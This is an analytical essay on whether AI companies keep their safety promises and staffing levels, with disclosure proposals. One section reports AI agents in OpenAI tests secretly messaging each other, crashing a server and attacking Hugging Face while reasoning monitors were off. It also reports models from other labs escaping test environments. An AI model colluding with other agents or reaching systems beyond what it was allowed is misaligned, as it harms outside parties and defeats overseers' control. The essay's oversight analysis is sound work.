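In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly from specialized chips. Ten months later, OpenAI closed the team, which then had about 25 members.

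*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing six people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to that share. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reset each quarter. The team could ask for extra chips between budgets, but executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn. His sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or equity, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, also said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

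One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings. The table shows what share of the July 2023 computing power the team would have received under each, with example figures for the third.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
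| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% |

A later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which is a weak source because it is a short summary. If that figure refers to the same computing power, OpenAI broke the promise on the first two readings. On the third, it was roughly on schedule when it closed the team, but the closure left no team to receive the large final share. Few readers of the 2023 announcement would have understood the promise in this third way.

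The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had since grown tenfold, the promised fifth would have been 2% of the new total.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then rehired him. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who led the team with Leike, had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work. The sources said he was the only member with enough influence to get the team more chips. The interview studies have no case like this, in which a team loses its sponsor but keeps its other staff.

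One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, Sutskever's exit may have made the problem worse but did not create it. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote after Leike resigned that safety work needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this as a shift from theorizing about future models to testing current ones. That research strategy is defensible and could justify giving the team fewer chips, but the company had not announced it when it was refusing the team's requests.

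The team had plenty of researchers, but it lacked someone with the authority to release the chips, a public record of how many it had received, and an outsider who could check that number.

### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes part of a voluntary promise legally binding. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements by these developers about whether they are following it. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

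The law therefore puts a company's safety promises on public record and lets an outside official enforce them. The company still writes the framework, runs the tests, judges the results and decides on the release, and it can promise as little as the law allows.

OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, which in places goes beyond the law. It wrote the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the law's requirements. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down". In the older framework, OpenAI says that it "will work with" outside testers when a launch warrants it and testers are available. In the newer one, it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. The newer framework also mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, while the older one requires safeguards during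 development for the most dangerous models.

The criticism is fair on those points. OpenAI's legal framework makes weaker commitments than its older framework, but it covers a wider range of harms. It applies to much smaller disasters than the older one, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation of the public, which OpenAI removed from the older framework in 2025.

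SB 53 does not set a minimum number of safety staff. If Marlow's framework said that four biologists would examine every model, Marlow could not lay off two of them without either publishing a change or breaking the law. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend writing "our team" instead, so that Marlow could lay off three without changing the framework.

Enforcement has barely begun. Some critics claimed that OpenAI broke California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Not For Private Gain noted this accusation in September 2026 but mentioned no penalty. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Proving that safeguards were inadequate would not prove that a company broke its own framework, which may have promised very little.

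### What the dates rule out

Critics of staff cuts often point to a cut and a failure at the same company. This argument can hold only if the cut came before the failure.

| Date in 2026 | Event at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | The company closes Mission Alignment |
| 12 May | AI agents in supposedly separate tests begin exchanging messages |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a test but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
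| 4 to 7 July | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI patches it and resumes the tests |
| By mid-July | The head of Safety Systems announces his exit; days later, agents attack Hugging Face |
| End of July | OpenAI reportedly closes Preparedness, which it denies |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | It restarts its largest training run |
| 20 September to 1 October | It pauses training of its most capable models |
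| 28 September | It announces a delay to GPT-6.1 Astra |

The reported end of Preparedness cannot have caused the attack, because the attack came first. The departure of Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, is also an unlikely cause, because the agents had already been exchanging messages for two months when he announced it. Mission Alignment closed early enough to have been a cause, but it was not responsible for monitoring tests. Based on timing alone, older changes could have contributed, such as the new Preparedness leadership of 2025 or the departures of 2024, but no public evidence connects them to the attack.

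The known mistakes seem to have come more from bad decisions than from unfilled jobs. One team noticed the agents' messages in May but did not understand their significance. The staff who investigated the suspicious activity in June let the test continue. When OpenAI rebuilt the crashed service, it accidentally wiped the agents' message board, which would have been useful evidence. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

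The automated monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests because, OpenAI explained, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Yet OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models in these tests were "operating with reduced safeguards" so that staff could measure their full hacking ability. The computing power required may also have been a factor, since OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much as the monitored models do.

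A failure caused by a shortage of experienced staff can still look like a bad decision. Somebody who had seen agents cooperate before might have recognized the messages in May. Checking this would require OpenAI to disclose who saw the messages, how long they had been in their jobs and how many other tests they were watching.

OpenAI's actions after the reorganization count against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that moving safety staff under research ended their influence. If it had, OpenAI would probably have kept training and released its models on time. Instead, it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold until late August. It stopped again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI said it had resumed training behind stronger barriers, which it had attacked using its own strongest models.

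The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is the most useful of these cases, because the company had a product ready to sell. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns about the model. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Evidently, there were people to run the tests, judge the results, and stop the release.

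But OpenAI made these decisions under unusual pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that the first pause was a response to the Hugging Face attack. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources towards safety at the time. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. Ahlawat and colleagues found that safety staff at other companies tend to have more influence just after a disaster, so OpenAI's decisions in the autumn of 2026 are weak evidence of how much influence its safety staff will have in a quiet year.

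OpenAI also had commercial concerns. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power. A pause in training could free some chips for paying customers. There is no evidence that this was the motive, and OpenAI says its new security measures caused expensive delays to its research.

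### Failures without staff cuts

Companies also miss commitments while their safety teams are intact. OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the chips it had promised, even while the team still had its researchers. By April 2026, OpenAI had gone a year without updating its safety framework, though by both accounts it still had a Preparedness team at the time.

Other companies had incidents like OpenAI's in 2026. Models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organizations' systems after staff accidentally left them in test environments that were not sealed off. These incidents suggest that agents can escape from tests at companies with quite different staffing histories. Anthropic had not, as far as is publicly known, broken up a safety team. Meta is a weaker comparison because it had cut thousands of jobs that spring. Neither incident proves that a company broke a specific promise.

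### Separating staffing from other causes

Staff cuts, a new executive and a rival's launch often come within a few months of each other. Each should affect a company's safety commitments somewhat differently.

| Possible cause | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Staffing | Tests slip in teams that lost people but not in similar teams at the same company |
| Competition | Tests slip across the company after a rival's launch and recover when the pressure eases |
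| Leadership | Tests slip after a new executive takes over the same staff |
| Law | Staff drop voluntary tests and keep the ones the law requires |

OpenAI's two frameworks could help separate the effect of law from the other effects. If OpenAI stopped using outside testers, which only the older framework commits it to using, but kept publishing the reports that the law requires, legal risk would explain this better than a general shortage of staff.

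Comparing two teams at the same company can help separate the effect of layoffs from the effect of competition. Suppose a company lays off half of its cybersecurity testers in March and none of its biology testers. In April a rival releases a better model, and every product manager at the company starts to rush. The share of tests finished before launch falls from 90% to 50% for the cybersecurity team and from 90% to 75% for the biology team. The rush probably explains about 15 points of the cybersecurity team's 40-point drop, since the biology team lost that much with all of its staff. The other 25 points are a reasonable estimate of the layoffs' effect.

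The estimate assumes that, without the layoffs, both teams' figures would have changed by the same amount. If Marlow cut the cybersecurity team because its tests were already running late, some of the 25 points would have been lost anyway. Several years of monthly figures from before the layoffs would show whether the two teams' results used to rise and fall together.

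## What companies disclose about safety staffing

Comparing staffing stability across teams requires monthly staffing figures for each team, which outsiders almost never have. Companies voluntarily disclose some totals, mostly for responsible AI staff, and the law requires them to disclose others, mostly for content moderators. None of the large AI developers appears to publish regular figures on how many people work in frontier safety or how often they leave.

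### Microsoft's count

Microsoft has given the clearest voluntary figure. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), more than 400 people at the company worked on responsible AI at the end of 2023, up from 350 in the middle of the year. Microsoft had promised in July 2023 to publish such a report annually, which went beyond the commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House that month.

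Microsoft had closed its best-known team, ethics and society, that March, but its total still grew that year. The seven or so people it laid off would have been about 2% of the 350.

More than half of the people in this total worked on responsible AI full-time, and the rest also had other duties. The total seems to include the more than 140 Responsible AI Champions in Microsoft's engineering and field teams. More than 50 champions joined in 2023, and the whole group grew by about 58 people in the second half of that year (16.6% of 350), so new champions could explain a good part of the growth. Microsoft also added full-time staff for red teaming and launch reviews but did not say how many. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) notes that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires.

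A total like this can rise even when people spend less time on the work. Suppose Marlow, the company with the CV assistant, has ten full-time reviewers. It lays off four and appoints 20 champions, who each give four hours a week. Marlow can now report 26 people working on responsible AI instead of ten, but their combined time on it has fallen from 400 hours a week to 320.

*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimates the share of Microsoft's AI employees who work on responsible AI. It treats the 400 people Microsoft reported as about 300 full-time jobs and divides by 7,133, an outside firm's estimate of Microsoft's AI employees in March 2023. The group considered the result, 4%, an upper limit because the AI workforce had presumably grown since. The calculation is rough because the 300 is a guess, and some responsible AI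 staff work in policy or sales and may not count as AI employees. Compared with Microsoft's whole workforce of about 221,000 in mid-2023, the 400 were roughly one employee in 550.

The governance sections of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and its 2026 successor describe roles, training and oversight meetings but give no new staffing total. The 2026 report instead gives figures for work done. For example, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and its red team did 1.5 times as much testing as the year before.

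Readers can learn little about staffing from counts of work unless they also know the number of staff. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program handled nearly 300 cases in 2023 and more than 450 in the year to June 2026. Each reviewer would now have about 50% more cases if the number of reviewers had stayed the same, but about 25% fewer if it had doubled.

### Other voluntary figures

Meta has reported 40,000 people in "safety and security", and the Trust & Safety Professional Association estimates that there are over 100,000 trust and safety professionals worldwide, as Blackwell notes. Meta probably employs less than two-fifths of the profession, because its figure also covers security and includes people who work for vendors.

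Meta's figure also stayed the same from 2021 to January 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg repeated it to a Senate committee, even though the company had laid off about 21,000 employees in between. The layoffs may have mostly spared safety and security, vendors' staff may have replaced the employees who left, or Meta may not have updated its count.

Frontier safety teams have disclosed less. In 2024, staff on Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote that the team had grown by 39% the previous year and by 37% so far that year. It had therefore nearly doubled, but they did not give its starting size.

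The best-known figure for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained. His estimate depends on whom he counted. For example, he might have counted someone who moved from long-term research to testing current models as a loss, while OpenAI might not.

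Outsiders have tried to measure turnover from online career profiles. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures cover all employees, so a company could lose most of a small safety team without much effect on its overall rate.

The Future of Life Institute asks companies about their safety teams in a questionnaire for its safety scorecard. Some companies have declined to answer.

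### Whether employment grew while teams closed

The number of people who work on AI safety and responsible AI has probably grown since 2022, despite the closures. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. His count includes nonprofits and universities, and he had to guess the size of many company teams. In recent studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners also report more dedicated roles.

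In a 2025 survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 77% of organizations were working on AI governance, and nearly all said they needed more staff for it. These answers may overstate the need, because people tend to think their employer needs more staff in their own field. Many AI governance jobs are also at companies that buy AI, such as a bank that hires someone to approve its chatbots, and these jobs do not replace model-testing jobs at developers like OpenAI.

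A team's headcount can also grow while its share of the company's staff falls. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and several thousand by 2026, so a team there could have tripled in size and still become a smaller part of the company.

Trust and safety staffing has probably shrunk, at least at the big platforms. X, Meta and TikTok have all cut staff or contractors in this area, and the best data on these cuts is for X.

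### The numbers Australia obtained from X

In June 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent X a legal notice with questions about how the company dealt with online hate, including questions about staff numbers before and after Elon Musk bought it. Under Australia's Online Safety Act, the regulator cannot force a platform to meet the government's general safety expectations, but it can seek a fine if the platform does not answer such a notice.

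X answered, and the regulator published the figures in January 2024.

| Staff at X | October 2022, before the purchase | End of May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety, worldwide | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

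eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* rounds the first fall up to a third. X had given estimates of its cuts before, but the regulator presented these figures as a first, according to TRT World's *Musk's X sheds over 1,000 staff from teams combating online hate* (2024).

X cut its safety staff by 30% overall, but the breakdown is much more informative than that total. X kept nearly nine in ten contract moderators but only one in five of the engineers, who build the tools that find abuse and pass it to moderators. Contract moderators seem to make up most of the staff counted, so the total mostly reflects their smaller cut.

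X also told the regulator that its responses to reports of hate had slowed by 20% for public posts and 75% for direct messages. The staff cuts may explain this, but X made other changes at the same time, including reinstating more than 6,000 banned accounts, which could have given the remaining moderators more to do. Blackwell cites research that found four times as much hate speech on the platform, as a proportion of posts, in the weeks after the purchase. The layoffs and the change of owner came within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

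The regulator called the combination of cuts and reinstated accounts a "perfect storm". It could not make X rehire anyone, and X did not break the law by having fewer engineers. The regulator had separately fined X US$388,000 the previous October for failing to answer questions about child abuse material. X challenged that fine in court and lost.

The figures also leave out turnover. X had 2,305 contract moderators in May 2023, but some of them may have joined within the previous year. If 1,000 had left and X's vendors had hired 692 replacements, the table would be the same.

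### Moderators by language in the European Union

Article 42 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish, twice a year, how many people moderate content for their EU service, broken down by official language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications and training, and report how accurate their automated moderation is in each language.

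The first reports came out in autumn 2023. X listed 2,294 moderators, including 81 for German and one for Dutch. TikTok listed 6,125 and YouTube 16,974. A senior official at the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, publicly pointed out that X had far fewer moderators than its rivals.

TikTok's larger user base explains only part of the difference in moderator numbers. X had about 112 million monthly users in the EU and TikTok about 136 million, or one moderator for every 49,000 users at X and one for every 22,000 at TikTok. Videos may take longer to review than short posts, so TikTok may need more moderators per user.

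In its next report, in spring 2024, X listed almost 20% fewer moderators, covering seven EU languages instead of 11. In May the Commission formally demanded details and internal documents about the cut, the clearest case of a regulator acting on published safety staffing figures. But the Commission had already opened a wider investigation of X, and the €120 million fine it imposed in December 2025 concerned X's verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The law does not set a minimum number of moderators.

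Companies have also counted moderators in different ways. A moderator who speaks German and Dutch can appear under both languages, so adding up the totals for each language may count some people twice. Moderators who work in English may spend most of their time on posts from outside the EU. The Commission has introduced a standard template for data from July 2025 onwards, which should make later reports easier to compare.

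Even a complete and accurate report would miss some losses of safety staff. Platforms generally report on the EU's 24 official languages, which don't include Catalan, so the end of the Catalan work in Barcelona would not be shown separately. The law also covers only moderation, so Google has to report on the staff who review YouTube videos in Danish, but not on how many people test whether Gemini can help someone make a weapon.

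### Securities filings and the EU code for AI models

A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020 requires public companies in the United States to describe their "human capital" to investors. They must report how many people they employ and any workforce measures they focus on in running the business, to the extent that these are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The commission considered requiring specific figures, such as turnover, but decided against it.

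Anthropic had to apply this rule when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. The rule requires the company to disclose its total number of employees, but not specifically how many work on safety. A company could still have to disclose a loss of safety staff if it was material. The sudden departure of half the safety researchers might well be material at a company whose customers choose it partly for its reputation on safety. But the company's own lawyers make that judgment first, and a gradual loss over three years would be easy to leave out.

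The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses staffing more directly. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories commit to defining who is responsible for managing severe risks and giving those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Model evaluators must have both technical skills and knowledge of the relevant subject, such as biology.

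The code does not specify how many staff are "enough". Signatories send their full safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. The office could therefore learn that a developer has two biologists while the public learns only that it has appropriate resources. Meta refused to sign the code.

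### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls and keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation.

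The accord had no dates at first. In December, the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company has promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
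| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | January 2027 |

The first promise is about staffing, but the published deadlines do not specify how large the team must be, whom it reports to or how long it must exist. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have people who monitor model safety, so they could keep the promise by renaming an existing group. A company could also form a team in December and close it in March.

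The auditor might make more difference, because an outsider could ask who is on the team and what they do. But Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. None of the five pledges requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or any staff numbers.

The table below compares what these rules and promises require.

| Source of the duty | Staff figure required | Who sees it |
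|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Moderators by language, twice a year | The public |
| Australian legal notice | Whatever the regulator asks about a platform's safety work | The regulator, which may publish it |
| US securities rule | All employees, if material | The public |
| EU code of practice | None; resources must be adequate | Mainly the AI Office |
| White House accord | None among the published deadlines | Nobody |

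Large platforms must publish how many moderators they have in Europe, and public companies usually publish how many people they employ. California's SB 53 does not require a staff figure. None of these measures requires a company to publish the size of its responsible AI or frontier safety team, or the turnover rate of any safety staff.

### What happened when nursing homes had to publish

American nursing homes used to report their own staffing for the two weeks before an annual inspection, and hardly anyone checked the figures. A 2010 law required figures based on payroll and other records that the government could audit. Since July 2016, every home that takes money from Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, has had to report how many hours each nurse and nursing aide works each day and whether each person is an employee or comes from an agency.

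The government publishes the results and uses them in rating each nursing home from one to five stars. The main figure is nursing hours per resident per day. If nurses and aides work 350 hours in one day at a home with 100 residents, the figure for that day is 3.5. Since 2022 the government has also published each home's turnover of nursing staff and administrators.

Jordan Rau (2018), in an analysis for Kaiser Health News, found that seven in ten nursing homes had lower staffing by payroll records than by the old method, by 12% on average. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, found that staffing dropped at weekends and rose around inspections. A single annual figure would have hidden both patterns. An AI company that counts its safety staff once a year, on a date it chooses, could similarly appear better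 staffed than it usually is.

The records also made turnover measurable. *High Nursing Staff Turnover in Nursing Homes Offers Important Quality Information* (Gandhi, Yu and Grabowski, 2021) reports that annual nursing staff turnover across homes had a median of 94% and a mean of 128%. Turnover was higher in homes with lower star ratings.

People may leave badly run homes, so that pattern doesn't show that turnover harms residents. *Health Care Staff Turnover and Quality of Care at Nursing Homes* (Shen, McGarry and Gandhi, 2023) partly addresses this problem by comparing each home with itself at different times. Inspectors found slightly more violations when a home's recent turnover was higher than usual. Permanent differences between homes can't explain this result, but a new manager who drove out staff and also ran the home badly could still produce it.

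Reported turnover depends heavily on how it is defined. Average turnover in the government's own figures was only a little over 50% when it began publishing them, partly because they leave out people who worked fewer than 120 hours in a 90-day period, many of whom leave quickly. Neither method is wrong, but a company free to choose between them could halve its reported turnover without retaining any more staff.

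It is much less clear whether publication led nursing homes to hire more staff. Homes across the country started reporting at the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar homes that did not publish. The pandemic then drove so many workers out of the industry that any effect of publication would be hard to detect. The government has also attached penalties to some of the figures. For example, a home with no registered nurse on site on four or more days in a quarter gets the lowest staffing rating. If homes hired in response to that penalty, it may explain more of any increase in staff than publication does.

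Staffing data from nursing homes helped the US government write a stricter rule in 2024, which required homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day and to have a registered nurse on site at all times. The industry sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck down the main requirements in 2025. The government repealed them that December, but homes still have to publish their staffing figures.

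Nursing homes are easier to compare than AI companies. There are about 15,000 of them doing much the same work, and the number of residents indicates how many staff each one needs. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they do not agree on what a safety team does. Job titles are also less reliable in AI. A registered nurse needs a license, but Marlow could report 20 more safety staff by changing the titles of 20 engineers, and its payroll records would match the new count.

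## Disclosure rules and job protections for safety staff

A law requiring AI companies to publish their safety staffing figures would protect jobs only if people with power over those companies reacted to reported cuts. Executives considering later cuts would then expect a similar reaction and might reconsider.

### How a published figure could prevent a cut

Suppose Marlow, the company with the CV assistant, could save $3 million by halving its safety team, but would lose $20 million if customers and job candidates reacted badly. The executive in charge thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone important will notice the cut, and a 40% chance that people who notice will act on it. The expected loss is $4 million (0.5 × 0.4 × $20 million), more than the saving, so she keeps the team. If she could lower the chance of anyone noticing to 30% by burying the figure in an appendix, the expected loss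 would be $2.4 million and the cut would pay.

Without official figures, critics have to guess how many people work on AI safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, based on a rough estimate of company staffing. A company can easily dismiss such an estimate, but it would find a number from its own payroll harder to dispute.

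Regulators are the most likely readers to notice a change, because reading such reports is part of their job. They may have little power to act on it, though, since few laws specify how many safety staff a company needs. Customers and recruits can act without legal power. An employer that uses the CV assistant could switch to a rival's product if one exists at a similar price. Researchers can choose where to work, and Lazzaro (2024) reported that distrust of OpenAI over safety might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to recruit, though the effect was not measured.

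Of the people who read these disclosures, investors are the least dependable opponents of cuts, because many will see a smaller safety team as a saving. If Marlow's share price rises after it discloses a cut, the company will have gained from the disclosure.

People can change their behavior simply because they expect to be checked. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that policymakers use the prospect of regulation to get companies to build up their responsible AI work. But an executive who plans to leave next year may not care how people react in two years, and another may find it cheaper to make the reported figure look better than to improve staffing.

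### What companies could report

The form below is mostly an illustration. It assumes that Marlow has grown and now has 100 safety staff.

| Item | What Marlow might report | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time equivalents by function | 30 in frontier safety, 20 in responsible AI, 50 in trust and safety | Illustration; EU law requires a count of moderators only |
| Share who are contractors | 35% | Illustration, borrowed from US nursing homes |
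| Turnover in the past year | 40% | Illustration, borrowed from US nursing homes |
| Vacancies | 12, five of them open for over six months | Illustration |
| Reporting line | The head of safety reports to the chief executive | Partly from Anthropic and the EU's code of practice |
| Power to delay a release | The head of safety can delay one for 30 days and did so twice | Illustration |
| Notice when a team named in the safety framework changes | Within 15 days | Illustration, adapted from deadlines for updating documents |

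Full-time equivalents measure working time, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. Reporting staff this way would stop a company from counting part-time volunteers as full-time staff.

The reporting line has the most support from existing proposals. Anthropic has proposed a transparency rule that would require each large developer to name one corporate officer with primary responsibility for its safety framework. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more demanding. The standard way for a large signatory to comply is to have a senior executive monitor how the company manages severe risks, and that executive must not also run research or product development. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, the job Mia Glaese took in 2026, could not fill that role.

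Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. Their list includes how staff can report incidents, how often the company reviews its practices and roughly how many employees can use each model. It does not include how many people work on safety.

The notice would fill a gap in existing rules. SB 53's 30-day deadline applies to changes to a safety framework, and the EU code's five-business-day deadline applies to updated model reports. But closing a team may not change either document, and none of the code's examples of reasons to update a model report concerns staff.

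OpenAI could have settled most of the dispute over whether its Preparedness team still existed with a one-page notice naming the subject leaders, their manager and whoever signed the combined assessment of a new model.

A notice rule that covers only the teams named in a company's safety framework has a loophole. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies on how openly they described their governance. Microsoft scored 90%, while Google DeepMind scored 10% because its framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The rule would therefore bind Microsoft more tightly than Google and give every company a reason to remove team names from its framework. To prevent this, the rule would first have to require companies to say which team does each job.

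### How a headcount can mislead

Marlow's safety headcount was 100 in both January and December, but 40 people left during the year and Marlow hired 40 others, so its turnover rate was 40%. The table compares Marlow with a company of the same size that lost and replaced five people, and assumes that the people who left had average experience and that their replacements arrived evenly through the year and stayed.

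| | Stable company | Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount in January and December | 100 | 100 |
| People who left | 5 | 40 |
| Turnover rate | 5% | 40% |
| Average time on the team in December, if it was three years in January | 3.8 years | 2.6 years |
| People still learning the job at any time, if that takes six months | 2 or 3 | 20 |

A turnover disclosure rule would have to define who counts as having left. If it excludes reviewers who move to product teams and stop doing safety work, a company could break up a whole safety team through transfers and report no turnover.

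Now suppose that on 1 January Marlow also gives the title "product safety engineer" to 50 product engineers, who still spend about a tenth of their time on safety. Marlow can report 150 safety staff, a rise of 50%, although the engineers' safety work adds up to only five full-time jobs. If none of the engineers leaves, its turnover rate also appears to fall from 40% to 27% (40 out of 150). Marlow could lay off 30 of its original safety staff without replacing them and still report 120, a rise of 20%.

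Reporting full-time equivalents would reveal most of this if the engineers recorded their hours honestly. A disclosure rule could also require Marlow to restate last year's figure under this year's definition. With the 50 engineers included, the total would be 150 in both years, and the growth would disappear.

Some relabelling is legitimate, because an engineer who builds filters full-time is arguably a safety worker whatever her title. People also disagree in good faith about who counts. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* listed 25 full-time equivalents at CFI, a research center. Someone who worked there replied that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work, which would make the figure about six.

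### Other objections to disclosure

Marlow could employ 200 reviewers and ignore them all, so a reader who saw only the headcount could overestimate the team's influence. This is the best reason to disclose whether the team can delay a release and how often it has used that power. If reviewers asked for ten delays and got two, readers would learn more from that than from any staffing total. The ratio could still mislead them, because a manager who wanted to improve it could discourage reviewers from asking.

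Companies can also start treating published staffing figures as targets. Suppose a company could write software that lets 40 moderators do the work of 80 with the same accuracy. If it feared bad headlines, it might keep the other 40 on pointless work or never write the software. Requiring companies to publish staffing without setting a minimum reduces this problem, especially if they can also report accuracy and workload. Some of the problem would remain because journalists would probably still rank companies by headcount.

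Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. If Marlow reported that its only two biology testers had left, it would tell rivals whom to recruit and criminals which safeguards might be weak. In a team that small, the figures would also identify individuals. Charnock and colleagues address similar worries about internal models and suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Belfield (2025) reports in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that sixteen companies accepted this principle in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to be open with the public unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information disproportionately, and to share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

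The drawback of this compromise is that recruits and customers cannot react to a figure that only the regulator sees. Marlow could publish its overall turnover rate, which covers 100 people and so is unlikely to help a criminal, along with the size of each function to the nearest ten. It could then send the number of biology testers to the regulator.

Reporting would be more of a burden for small companies. A startup with 12 employees may have one person who does safety work one day a week, and it would gain little from calculating a turnover rate. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggests limiting its proposed rules to companies above a certain size, for example $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The EU code's safety chapter also applies to few companies. The chairs who led its drafting expected it to cover about 5 to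 15, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

These thresholds suit frontier safety but would miss much responsible AI work. A company with $50 million in revenue that builds no models can sell a tool that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants. For such companies, a shorter form with headcount and turnover rate might be enough, since both come mostly from payroll records.

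The hardest objection to answer is that requiring companies to disclose cuts to safety staff could discourage hiring. Suppose one company hires 50 safety staff and later cuts them to 30, while its rival has ten throughout. The first company has to report a 40% cut and the second reports no change, although the first still has three times as many safety staff. An executive who expects bad publicity from reporting such a cut may decide not to hire the 50 in the first place.

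This fear is most reasonable when disclosure is voluntary, because a company that publishes nothing avoids the headline. If every large company has to publish both the size of its team and any change in it, the rival's ten are visible too. A company could also say in advance that some jobs are temporary, such as extra moderators for an election. It is hard to predict whether this would reassure executives, because nobody has tried such a rule on AI safety teams.

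### Protecting the post instead

Three existing laws also make it hard to remove a person whose job is to check on their own employer.

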